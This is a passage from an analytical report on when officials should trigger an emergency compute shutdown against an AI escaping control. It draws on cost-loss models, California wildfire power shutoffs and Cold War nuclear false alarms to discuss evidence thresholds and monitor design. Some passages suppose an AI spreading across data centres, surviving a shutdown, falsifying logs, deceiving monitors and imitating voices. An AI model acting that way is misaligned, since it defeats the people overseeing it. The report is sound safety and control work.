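| 10,000 deaths | 0.05 | 0.2% | 2,000 | one every 43 years |
| 10,000 deaths | 0.005 | 2% | about 20,000 | one every 430 years |

Making an action a tenth as effective raises the threshold as much as making it ten times as harmful. If e fell to 0.0001, the shutdown would kill as many people as it saved, 10,000, so even certainty that the threat was real wouldn't justify it. For the actions considered here, e is harder to estimate than C. Blackouts and cloud outages provide some evidence about C, but nobody has used a shutdown against an AI that was trying to survive it. Also, e may fall while officials wait for better evidence, because the AI may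 be spreading.

Disobedience affects the threshold differently from ineffectiveness. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add to the cost-loss model a compliance rate, the probability that people act on a warning. If half the population ignores an order, that half loses the protection but also avoids the cost. The total cost and benefit both fall by half, so the threshold stays the same, although the order achieves less. This wouldn't hold for sheltering against an infection if the people who stayed at home later caught the disease from those who didn't. They would bear the full cost for less than the full benefit, which lowers e and raises the threshold.

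The base rate greatly affects how strong a warning must be to reach the threshold, though it doesn't change the threshold itself. If the weekly chance of the threat were 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in a million, the required likelihood ratio would be about 20,000. If it were 1 in 10,000, a ratio of 2 would be enough. Since nobody knows the base rate of loss of control, two careful people could agree on C, e and L and still differ by a factor of 10,000 on how strong the evidence must be.

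If the weekly base rate were above 0.02 percent, or roughly 1 percent a year, the example would justify a shutdown even without a warning sign. Some people think the risk is that high. But the same conclusion would then hold every week, so it would support banning the dangerous systems permanently, and the cost of one brief emergency shutdown would be the wrong value for C.

### When the stakes are enormous

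The threshold falls toward zero as L rises. If the AI could kill all 8 billion people alive, the threshold in the example would be 1 in 400,000. Counting the people who would otherwise be born in future centuries could push it below 1 in a billion. Anyone who can describe a large enough catastrophe could then justify a shutdown on almost no evidence.

A closely related problem in philosophy is Pascal's mugging, which *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. A stranger threatens an astronomical punishment unless the victim hands over some resources. The victim considers the threat almost certainly empty, but the punishment is so large that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it makes handing them over the better choice on average. Pascal's wager about God involved an infinite reward, but the same problem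 arises when the stake is finite and very large.

One reply is that the action may hardly work against a threat that large. An AI able to kill everybody would probably be better than a weaker one at surviving a shutdown, so e should fall as L rises. Vermeer's doubts about stopping an AI that has already spread worldwide support this. If L rises from 100 million to 8 billion and e falls from 0.5 to 0.00625, the shutdown still saves an expected 50 million people and the threshold is still 0.02 percent. But the reply works only if e keeps falling as fast as L grows. Somebody who thinks a shutdown has even a 1 percent chance of saving humanity, and who includes future generations in L, will get a tiny threshold again.

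The action might also disable the people fighting the threat. If a grid cut stopped hospitals, laboratories and emergency communications, an engineered pathogen could kill more people than it otherwise would. In that case e is negative, and no value of p justifies acting. A larger L doesn't justify it either, because L also multiplies the additional harm. This is the strongest of the replies where it applies, but whether it applies depends on facts about each action. It hardly applies to disconnecting a single data centre when the AI is still inside and the defenders don't need the building. And if officials don't know whether e is positive or negative, they have to weigh the two possibilities, which requires the kind of guess they were trying to avoid.

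Errors also recur, because an official who acts on one very weak warning should act on every other warning that is just as strong. With 8 billion lives at stake and the same base rate, a likelihood ratio of 2.5 is enough to justify a shutdown. Acting on a detector that caught 90 percent of real threats at that ratio would cause about 19 needless shutdowns and 187,000 deaths a year, and most people would call that policy absurd.

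But the formula already counts those deaths, and they equal the expected number of lives saved. Repetition alone can't show that the calculation is wrong, though it can show that the inputs were. The nineteenth shutdown in a year would do more harm than the first, because hospitals would have run out of fuel and companies out of money, and it would achieve less if people had stopped believing the warnings. So C and e can't be treated as fixed for a policy of frequent shutdowns. A supporter of acting could accept all this but argue that the present case is exceptional and won't recur, which is hard to disprove in advance.

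The last reply is that nobody can estimate such small probabilities well. Richardson's rule of acting when the probability exceeds C / L works only if the forecasts are reliable, meaning that events forecast at 20 percent happen about 20 percent of the time. Meteorologists can check this against thousands of past days and correct forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. But with one warning every four years and a 1-in-5,000 chance that each is real, a real case would occur about once every 20,000 years on average. An expert who says 1 in 5,000 could just as easily have said 1 in 500,000, and only the first figure justifies a shutdown in the example.

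This is a good reason to distrust any argument that multiplies a guessed probability by a huge loss. It isn't a reason to treat the probability as zero, because the guess could be too low as well as too high.

Other decision rules avoid the problem but can give too little weight to the stakes. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) is about choosing between moral theories, but the same trade-off applies here. It defines fanaticism as being too sensitive to stakes and not sensitive enough to probabilities. One alternative it considers uses the median instead of the average, so once one theory has a probability above 50 percent, the rule ignores all the others, however much is at stake. An official who reasoned that way would never act on a threat with a probability of 40 percent. The paper suggests looking for a compromise between the two extremes.

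*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) examines a different rule, stochastic dominance. One option beats another only if, for every level of loss, it is no more likely to lead to a loss at least that bad, and for some level it is less likely. This avoids the conclusion that one must pay any finite price for a lottery ticket whose average prize is infinite. But neither option dominates in the shutdown example, because shutting down makes 10,000 deaths certain, while doing nothing leaves a larger chance of 100 million. The rule would permit either choice, so it would not help an official decide between them.

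A practical trigger seems to work best with a minimum standard of evidence that stays the same however large L is. Designers could set C, e and L in writing before any emergency, and act only on warnings with a measured false-alarm rate. Engineers can measure that rate by counting how often a detector sounds during the many weeks without a catastrophe. They can estimate how often it would catch a real threat by staging realistic attacks, though a real AI might behave differently. Combining several detectors could strengthen the evidence. The drawback is that such a standard will sometimes forbid an action that the formula recommends, and the threat could be real on one of those occasions.

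### California's wildfire power shutoffs

Several times a year, California's electricity companies decide whether to cut the power in dry, windy weather to prevent wildfires. In these conditions, a branch hitting a power line or a fallen line can start a fire that burns thousands of homes. The state's regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), allows these public safety power shutoffs only as a last resort. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of northern and central California, has published its criteria in unusual detail.

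According to PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 15, 2026* (2026), the company first checks a set of minimum conditions and doesn't normally consider a shutoff unless all of them hold. Sustained wind must exceed 19 miles an hour, and relative humidity must be below 30 percent. The other conditions concern how dry the dead wood is, how green the living vegetation looks from above, and whether a fire, once started, would have more than a 20 percent chance of becoming catastrophic.

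If those conditions hold, any one of three further criteria can lead to a shutoff. The first is a score that combines the chances that the weather will cause a fault, that the fault will start a fire and that the fire will become catastrophic. PG&E trained the fault model on about 650,000 past outages, but nobody has a comparable record for loss of control. The second is met if simulated fires have flames longer than 10 feet and spread faster than about 0.4 miles an hour. The third covers dangerous trees and damaged equipment that inspectors have found but crews haven't yet dealt with.

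The simulation criterion can justify a shutoff even where a fault is unlikely, because the fire would be so destructive. PG&E therefore faces the problem of enormous stakes, which it controls by setting fixed minimum conditions for a shutoff. These conditions rule out a shutoff on a damp, still day, however destructive the simulated fire.

PG&E then compares the harm of a fire with the harm of the shutoff. For the fire, its Risk-Benefit Tool uses the simulations to estimate deaths and destroyed buildings. For the shutoff, it multiplies the number of customers by the expected length of the outage and converts the result into deaths, using a rate derived from earlier shutoffs and from large blackouts such as the one in New York in 2003. It also adds financial losses and gives extra weight to customers who depend on electricity for medical reasons. The tool divides the fire total by the shutoff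 total, and a result above one supports a shutoff.

That resembles the formula, but PG&E doesn't list the probability of a fire among the inputs. If the tool leaves it out, a result above one shows only that a fire would be worse than a shutoff. If a fire would do 50 times as much harm, the threshold for a shutoff is a 2 percent chance of fire, but the tool would support one even at 0.1 percent. PG&E does estimate the probability of a fire earlier in the process, but it compares it with a fixed cut-off that doesn't depend on how many people would lose power.

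The company's meteorologist can also recommend a shutoff even when the tool's result favors leaving the power on. PG&E says it allows this because the simulations cover only the first eight hours of a fire and can greatly understate the damage. *Consideration of Extremes in Utility Risk Models* (2026), a staff draft from California's Wildfire Safety Advisory Board, examines whether such models adequately represent realistic extreme fires.

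### What went wrong in October 2019

Between 9 and 12 October 2019, PG&E carried out what was then the largest planned power shutoff in California's history. Nearly 2 million people lost power, websites and call centres crashed, and local officials didn't know what to tell residents, according to FOX 11's *Power shutoffs should be last resort, regulators warn*. Carrier Management (2021) reports that PG&E did not adequately warn about 50,000 customers, and cites an Associated Press finding that only a handful of the company's emergency staff had trained in the state's standard disaster procedures.

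PG&E's *15 Things You Need to Know* says that inspectors found more than 100 cases of damage after the shutoff, including trees on lines and fallen wires, and that any of them could have started a fire if the power had been on. That count can't show how many would have started fires, or how many of those fires would have become catastrophic. Customers can't see a disaster that a shutoff prevented, so they have only the company's word that it was coming.

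A shutoff also protects only against fires from the lines it turns off. On 23 October, during another shutoff, the Kincade Fire started in Sonoma County. State investigators later blamed a PG&E transmission line that the company had left on. PG&E lists 77,758 acres burned and 434 structures affected. In the formula's terms, customers bore C, but e was lower than they had hoped.

The official investigations criticised how the companies prepared for the shutoffs and how they weighed the harm the shutoffs would do. In their first report, the regulator's staff explicitly did not evaluate whether the shutoffs were justified, as RCRC, an association of rural counties, pointed out. In its final ruling in June 2021, the CPUC (2021) found that PG&E and the two other large utilities had not reasonably considered the risks that the shutoffs themselves posed to public safety. They had concentrated on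 the fires and given too little thought to C, and leaving out part of C makes the threshold for acting too low.

The commission gave the companies a financial reason to correct this by requiring them to give up the revenue from electricity they couldn't sell during future shutoffs until they showed they were better at identifying and weighing the harm to the public. PG&E also received a $106 million penalty for its conduct that autumn, although earlier credits to customers reduced what it still owed to $20 million.

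### What changed afterwards

Most of the later improvements made shutoffs smaller. According to SFBay, PG&E installed more than 1,000 switches that can isolate a small part of the grid and strengthened over 600 miles of line. A stronger line is less likely to start a fire in a given wind, so the company can leave it on in worse weather. By 2026, PG&E was assessing the danger in areas of 0.7 square kilometres, down from 4. In a letter to the regulator, the company's chief executive, Poppe (2021), described a new wildfire risk model and criteria that account for trees tall enough to hit a line. PG&E also has 13 small local grids that can keep essential services running during an outage (PG&E, 2026).

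PG&E (2026) reports that the number of customers affected by its shutoffs fell from more than 2 million in 2019 to about 18,000 in 2025. The company credits its improvements, but some years also have less dangerous weather. A single shutoff can exceed the 2025 total. CBS News' *Nearly 70,000 PG&E customers lose power across California amid fire concerns* reports that one shutoff, which PG&E described as among its largest in years, cut off more than 68,300 customers in 25 counties, and that some residents saw only bright skies and wondered what the danger was. Shutoffs can reach places with calm weather because the line that serves a town may cross a windy ridge many miles away.

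Smaller shutoffs reduce C, which lowers the threshold if the fire they prevent would be as bad as before. A company that can cut off 5,000 customers where it once had to cut off 50,000 is therefore right to act on weaker evidence, and a larger share of its shutoffs will probably be false alarms.

PG&E's power shutoff of 15 July 2026 may have been a false alarm. The company cut off 5,186 customers in eight counties, and after gusts of up to 55 miles an hour its crews found no damage and nothing that could have started a fire. Restoring power took 3.6 hours on average once the weather had cleared. The inspection doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, since a 5 percent chance of a disaster can justify acting even though 19 times out of 20 there would be no disaster. PG&E inspects its lines after every shutoff, so it can build the much longer record needed to show whether its probabilities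 are about right.

Southern California Edison has been moving towards shutting off power earlier. It changed its shutoff formula and wind limits for 2026 and told customers to expect more frequent and longer shutoffs, according to CBS News' *SoCal Edison says Public Safety Power Shutoffs "could happen more frequently"* (2026). A few months earlier, the US Department of Justice had sued the company, alleging that its equipment was connected to the start of the Eaton Fire, which killed 19 people.

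## What the nuclear false alarms show

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built radars and satellites to detect a nuclear missile attack early enough to respond. These systems raised many false alarms, and the four best known came between 1979 and 1995. In November 1979, a simulated attack appeared on live American screens, and in June 1980 a failed chip put random numbers of missiles on some of the same screens. A Soviet satellite system raised a false alarm in September 1983, and a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russia in January 1995. Each time, officers had only minutes to judge the warning, and a mistaken launch could have killed hundreds of millions of people.

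The US government has declassified many records of the American alarms, including minute-by-minute accounts. For the other two, historians depend mostly on interviews and on what they know about Soviet and Russian procedures.

### How American officers checked a warning

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian headquarters in Colorado, received data from every American warning sensor. It sent its analysis to two command posts that served the Pentagon and a third at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated this system after the alarms of June 1980. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes two main safeguards, which were confirmation by a second kind of sensor and a series of conference calls among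 increasingly senior officials.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch, and radars later track the missile itself. Few harmless events cause false warnings from both, because heat and radar echoes are physically different signals. Sunlight on a cloud can look like rocket exhaust to a satellite, but a radar finds no missile there. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland reported an attack after picking up echoes from the Moon, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012). The Moon produces no exhaust for an infrared satellite to detect. The US military calls confirmation by both kinds of sensor dual phenomenology. The Nautilus Institute describes how US Strategic Command, SAC's successor, uses it to judge a possible launch.

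Confirmation takes time, and the time available depends on where the missile comes from. A land-based missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive. A missile from a submarine near the coast could have arrived much sooner and destroyed many of the sensors and command posts.

When a sensor reported something, duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater give the official counts:

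| Conference | 1979 | 1980, to 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The second row is the closest to a count of false alarms, with 147 in 18 months, or about two a week. The first row greatly overstates the number of alarms because officers also held routine conferences whenever someone repositioned a sensor. None of the rows counts computer errors that officers dismissed without a conference. NORAD thought these happened two or three times a year but kept no records of them before June 1980.

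One of the four threat assessment conferences followed a real launch. On 15 March 1980 a Soviet submarine force fired four missiles in training. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told the White House in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that one of the missiles might have been heading for an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

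Odom was also on the line at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, when one of three radars on the West Coast indicated that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), he described listening to NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, and wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. He thought the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started a call that included Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The officer held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

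Written procedure left less room for that kind of judgment. Under a February 1977 White House notification table, published by the National Security Archive, a threat assessment went straight to a missile attack conference if NORAD reported medium or high confidence. Odom pointed out that he could have connected the president at once, but the data would have been too uncertain for a confident decision.

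The order in which sensors report is also evidence. In June 1978, a radar that normally detects missiles near the end of their flight raised an alarm, though the sensors that should have detected them first had not raised one. Odom (1978) wrote in *Daily Report Item* that this made an attack very unlikely from the beginning. NORAD found a computer error within seven minutes.

### The simulated attack of November 1979

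On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. The warning came from software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers, and the simulation had somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander told the Air Force chief of staff that four months of tests had not reproduced the exact fault, which could have been human error, computer error or both (Hartinger 1980).

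The Pentagon's operations officer called a threat assessment conference. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described what followed in a memo to Carter, included in the White House file *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Within 60 seconds, officials at SAC and the Pentagon saw signs that didn't fit a real attack. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and detected none. The satellites had detected no launches either. According to Brown, the officers judged the warning false in under six minutes. A short Air Force chronology, *November 9, 1979*, puts NORAD's assessment at eight minutes after the data appeared, so the two times may refer to different events.

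By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though Carter wasn't on board.

The National Security Archive calls it a distortion to blame a technician for loading the wrong training tape, as popular accounts often do. Accounts also disagree about how the nuclear forces responded. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, writes that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that nobody activated a nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. He had an interest in reassuring the president, but he was also writing a top-secret memo within days of the event. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, says that missile launch centres received a preliminary warning, which could have happened without any formal change of alert. The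 claim that crews boarded their bombers may come from confusion with June 1980, when they certainly did.

The most famous story about the November 1979 false alarm may instead describe the one in June 1980. In the story, Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200, and calls again to cancel the alarm one minute before Brzezinski was going to telephone Carter. The former defence secretary Robert Gates dated the call to November 1979 in his memoirs, and the Archive's 2012 account follows him. But Forden places the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, dates the call to 3 June 1980 but still gives the simulation software as the cause. The hour and the missile numbers fit June better, but it was the November alarm that the software caused.

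### The faulty chip of June 1980

Pavel Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the alarms from declassified records. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. By 2:27 the duty controller had ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter that SAC did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous, so that the bombers could escape if the attack was real.

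NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. SAC's screen cleared, and at about 2:29 the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board.

The false displays then returned. SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles at 2:31, and the Pentagon's showed 200 submarine missiles at 2:37. The Pentagon's duty officer opened a missile display conference at 2:39. Soon afterwards his display showed 220 land-based missiles that had already landed, which everyone present could see was untrue. NORAD judged the information false at 2:40, yet at 2:49 the duty officer moved up to a threat assessment conference.

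Hart and Goldwater explain that he called the conference to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous and sees no good reason for the conference, which prompted the Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post. According to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, the president's command plane had also taxied out for take-off before a senior officer told the crew to hold. SAC ended its alert at 2:58, 33 minutes after the first false missile appeared.

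A chip worth less than 50 cents caused the false alarm. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles. The chip randomly changed some zeros to twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed nothing wrong, and its officers could not see what they were transmitting.

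The officers at the other posts had reason to disbelieve their screens, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow any pattern an attack would produce, and the numbers differed from post to post. They had most of this information within minutes. Podvig concludes that having a person in the loop guarantees little when the person is working through a checklist, and he suggests that the checklist should have included an option to report that the display couldn't be trusted.

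The same fault had appeared for six seconds on 28 May, when officers dismissed it. It returned on 6 June while NORAD was running its computers as it had on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the error. New software meant to catch the error missed it. SAC sent its crews to start their engines again, although everyone had known for three days that the system was producing false missile warnings. The Pentagon's display conference ended after about two minutes, but SAC kept its alert going for another 13 minutes. This time, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers didn't escalate to a threat assessment.

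NORAD then changed the line-check message so that it no longer contained missile numbers, and installed a display of what it was sending out. The command posts kept a voice line open to one another. SAC would now wait to start engines until it had medium or high confidence from NORAD or data directly from the sensors, according to *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper in the National Security Archive.

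### Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet satellite alarm

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a land-based missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, the bunker near Moscow that received the satellites' data. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were very tense.

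The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a glancing angle, so a rising missile would stand out against black space and clouds were less likely to reflect sunlight into the sensor. But Forden explains that on that night the Sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up in a way that maximised the reflection from high clouds. It may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service the year before.

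Petrov later said he doubted the alarm mainly because nobody starts a nuclear war with only five missiles. His superiors had told him repeatedly to expect a massive strike. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016).

The radar was the only independent evidence among these, but the lack of a radar detection meant little at first, because a radar on the ground can't detect a missile that is still below the horizon. The equivalent American radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of a 30-minute flight. If the Soviet radars were similar, they would have shown nothing for roughly the first half of the flight, whether or not missiles had been launched. During that time, Petrov had to rely on his idea of what an American attack would look like and his low opinion of the satellites.

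The computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically. Petrov called his superiors and insisted that it was false. Above him were the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, and only the top of that chain could decide how to respond. Many accounts nevertheless describe him as the last barrier to war. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022) says his decision "almost certainly averted a nuclear disaster," and Forden and Kimball both repeat the claim that he refused to pass the alert on.

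There is good reason to doubt that the Soviet Union would have launched if Stanislav Petrov had confirmed the alarm. In 1983 its forces planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. An alarm that reached the highest level could have led the General Staff to issue a preliminary command preparing the forces to retaliate, but the missiles would have stayed in their silos until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil. The military was developing a faster option for firing while an attack was still under way, though it too would have required explosions first.

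Forden, however, thinks the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the sunlight had produced hundreds of false missiles instead of five. Plans can also break down under pressure, and a preliminary command would have raised the danger even if no missile left its silo. Still, the argument that there would have been no launch is based on how the forces worked, while the popular story is based mainly on Petrov's remark about five missiles. Petrov probably prevented a serious scare. His judgment deserves the same credit whether or not he prevented a launch, because he couldn't have known that the scare would have gone no further.

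The surviving evidence is thin. One semi-official Russian history dates the alarm to July 1983, probably by mistake. The Center for Arms Control puts NATO's Able Archer exercise 11 days after the alarm, but the exercise took place about six weeks after it.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It climbed to nearly 930 miles on a course away from Russia. Forden writes that it looked to Russian radar crews like a Trident missile from an American submarine, on a path to detonate its warhead high in the atmosphere and blind their radars. Such a detonation could have been the start of a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch, but the news evidently hadn't reached the radar crews.

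President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase let him see the warning data and talk to his military advisers. Forden says Russia was briefly poised to launch a full-scale attack, but his analysis suggests the briefcase should have shown that no massive attack was following, because Russian satellites were watching the American missile fields around the clock. He infers this from the satellites' coverage, not from any record of what Yeltsin saw. The satellites couldn't have ruled out a single missile from a submarine.

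The table compares the four alarms. "Time available" is the time before a real attack would have arrived, except for 1995, where it is Forden's estimate of how long the alarm lasted.

| Alarm | Time available | Who assessed it | What contradicted it | How far the response went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | A few minutes for submarine missiles, about 30 for others | Officers at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon | Silent satellites and radars | Fighters and the president's command plane took off |
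| June 1980 | The same | The same | Silent sensors, and screens that disagreed | Bomber crews started engines, and one command plane took off |
| September 1983 | About 30 minutes | Petrov, with three levels above him | Too few missiles, and later silent radars | The alarm and Petrov's denial went up the chain |
| January 1995 | Probably under 10 minutes | Radar crews, commanders and Yeltsin | The rocket's course, and probably the satellites | Yeltsin activated his briefcase |

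### Can redundancy cause accidents?

Redundancy means having backups, so that one failure doesn't bring down the whole system. If two independent checks each fail one time in 100, both will fail together only one time in 10,000. The political scientist Scott Sagan challenged this reasoning in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and in later work on guarding nuclear sites. Backups make a system more complicated, so its parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw. People may be less careful if they know somebody else is also checking. An organisation that feels safer may also run greater risks, such as keeping its weapons ready to fire at shorter notice.

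One of his examples is a false alarm during the Cuban missile crisis that wouldn't have happened without an extra warning radar. In October 1962 the US military turned a radar in Moorestown, New Jersey, towards Cuba to fill a gap in its warning system. The operators were running a simulated launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they reported a real missile heading for Florida.

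The line-check message of 1980 is a similar case. NORAD sent it to make the warning system more dependable, but it allowed a failing chip to make false missile warnings appear on the screens. NORAD's own data travelled by a separate route, so the people best able to recognise the fault did not see it.

Sagan also objects to blaming such events on a cheap chip or a careless technician, because this lets an organisation avoid asking why its system was so easy to upset. The National Security Archive's documents support him. Before November 1979, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for running tests, and its superiors refused for lack of funds. After that month's false alarm, Brown assured Carter that new rules had made a repeat impossible. The rules may have prevented that fault from recurring, but the chip failed about seven months later.

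Others argue that the checks worked. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the country at all close to nuclear war, since people had correctly judged the data to be false and prevented anything irrevocable. Brown credited redundancy for the quick recovery in 1979, because SAC and the Pentagon had direct lines from some of the sensors. In a 1980 memo that Time later quoted, he told Carter there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data. A commentator for Warrior Maven, a defence website, calls claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated and points out that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

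The documents support both sides, because some backups exposed false alarms and others caused them. Satellites and radars, which measure different things, revealed that the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 were false. The additional message caused the June alarms, and the additional radar caused the one in 1962. Brown could not have known that there was "no chance", though. The officers in 1979 and 1980 could dismiss the warnings on their screens because the sensors detected no missiles. Sagan asks what would have happened if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if there had been a political crisis. The March 1980 training launch came only ten weeks before the chip first failed.

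### What a record without a war can prove

The absence of an accidental nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980 had carried a 10 percent chance of ending in war, the chance of getting through all four without war would still have been 66 percent. If the risk of accidental war had been 1 percent every year from 1979 to 2026, the chance of no war would have been about 62 percent.

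The record is, however, evidence against very high estimates. If the risk of war were 10 percent every year, the chance of no war over the same period would be below 1 percent. Even this inference needs some caution, because a full nuclear war might have left nobody to compile the record.

Between January 1979 and June 1980, about one in 37 possible threats led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference. But the levels of conference were not independent barriers. The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 both stopped because the satellites and radars detected no missiles. If both kinds of sensor had seemed to confirm an attack, the more senior people in the later conferences would have had little other evidence to consider.

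The record also contains no missed nuclear attacks, because nobody launched one. Officers who dismissed every warning would have been right every time. The best evidence that the sensors could detect a real attack comes from non-nuclear launches. Forden notes that American satellites detected every Scud missile Iraq fired in the Gulf War. That is evidence that the satellites work, but it doesn't show whether officers would recognise a real attack after months of false alarms. Hart and Goldwater raised the related question of whether the command posts could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first.

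### Why Petrov is a poor model for an AI shutdown

Petrov's choice differed from a shutdown decision in ways that made restraint much easier to justify, so his story is a weaker argument for restraint in shutdown decisions than it may seem.

Launching on warning would have saved few lives, because Soviet missiles couldn't have stopped American ones already in the air. At most they could have destroyed some weapons the United States was holding back. In the formula for the action threshold, e, the share of the loss averted, was close to zero, while C, the harm done by launching, was enormous. If only lives count, the threshold was probably above 100 percent, so even certainty of an attack wouldn't have justified launching. Military planners would reply that being ready to retaliate saves lives by deterring an attack. That is a reason to keep the ability to retaliate, but the Soviet Union could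 retaliate without launching on warning.

The Soviet Union had little to lose by waiting, because the radars would show within minutes whether an attack was real, and its submarines and some of its land-based missiles would survive even if it was.

A compute shutdown might prevent most of the harm if it came while the AI was still in a few data centres, and it would do far less damage than a nuclear war. An hour later, the AI might have copied itself elsewhere, and the same order could achieve almost nothing. There may also be no equivalent of the radar that soon shows whether missiles are really coming. An official who waits because Petrov waited could gain no new evidence and lose the only chance to act.

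Petrov's main reason for doubt doesn't apply to AI either. He had a definite idea of how an American attack would begin, and five missiles didn't fit it. Nobody has a comparable picture of how an AI would escape control, and it could well start with a few odd events on a few machines. A capable AI might also falsify the logs and deceive the people who were supposed to confirm the alarm, whereas a missile can't hide the heat of its motor.

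SAC's order to start the bombers' engines is a closer comparison to a national shutdown in its urgency. The controller acted within two minutes on a single ambiguous display because delay could have meant losing the bombers. Hart and Goldwater called the step prudent. It did little direct harm beyond using fuel and costing the crews sleep, and the crews could undo it by switching the engines off. SAC still tightened its rule for starting engines after two false alarms in four days. A national shutdown could kill people, so its trigger should require more evidence than starting an engine, but much less than launching a missile.

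### Design lessons that still apply

The lessons that still apply despite these differences are mostly about how evidence reaches the person who decides. A second source helps only if its whole path is separate, including the computers and cables between the sensor and the screen. In 1980 the satellites and radars worked correctly, but a faulty chip in the link between NORAD and the other command posts caused a false alarm. For a compute shutdown, two monitoring programs that read the same logs would count as one source. A power meter that the AI can't alter would be a better second source, as long as its readings don't pass through the network under suspicion.

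Tests should run on separate equipment, and routine messages should look nothing like an alarm. Staff at the centre that issues a warning need to see exactly what everyone else is receiving. A telephone line that doesn't depend on the warning computers lets them correct a false display, but if an AI could imitate voices, listeners would also need to verify who is speaking.

Hart and Goldwater recommended that the people who decide whether an attack is real should remain separate from those who respond to it. Nobody they asked disagreed, but they admitted that there had been little or no formal study of the question. SAC's behaviour on 6 June gives the recommendation some support. SAC's job was to save the bombers, and it kept its crews on alert long after the conference had ended. A team responsible for stopping a rogue AI could also be biased towards treating an alarm as real, while a company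 that would lose money in a shutdown could be biased towards dismissing it.

Procedures should also specify who can end an alarm and on what evidence. On 3 June NORAD gave its negative answer several times before anyone treated it as final. The officer in charge should be able to declare a source unreliable and discard its readings without first calling in more senior officers, because involving each higher level of command triggers further automatic precautions. If the officer in charge had been able to do this on 3 June, the Pacific Command's aircraft could have stayed on the ground.

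Finally, operators should record every false alarm, including those that last a few seconds. NORAD hadn't kept such records, so nobody could say how often its computers reported missiles that didn't exist. Without that number, nobody can work out how much a warning should raise the probability of a real threat.

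## What evidence should count, and how much

As the nuclear alarms showed, a second sensor strengthens a warning only if it fails for different reasons from the first. The monitors that would detect an AI out of control mostly run on the same networks and read the same records, so their designers need to know how much overlap they can accept.

### The arithmetic of two sensors

Suppose each of two sensors gives a false alarm in 1 of every 100 weeks, and officials act only when both sound in the same week. If the sensors fail independently, both will give false alarms in 1 of every 10,000 weeks, or about once every 190 years.

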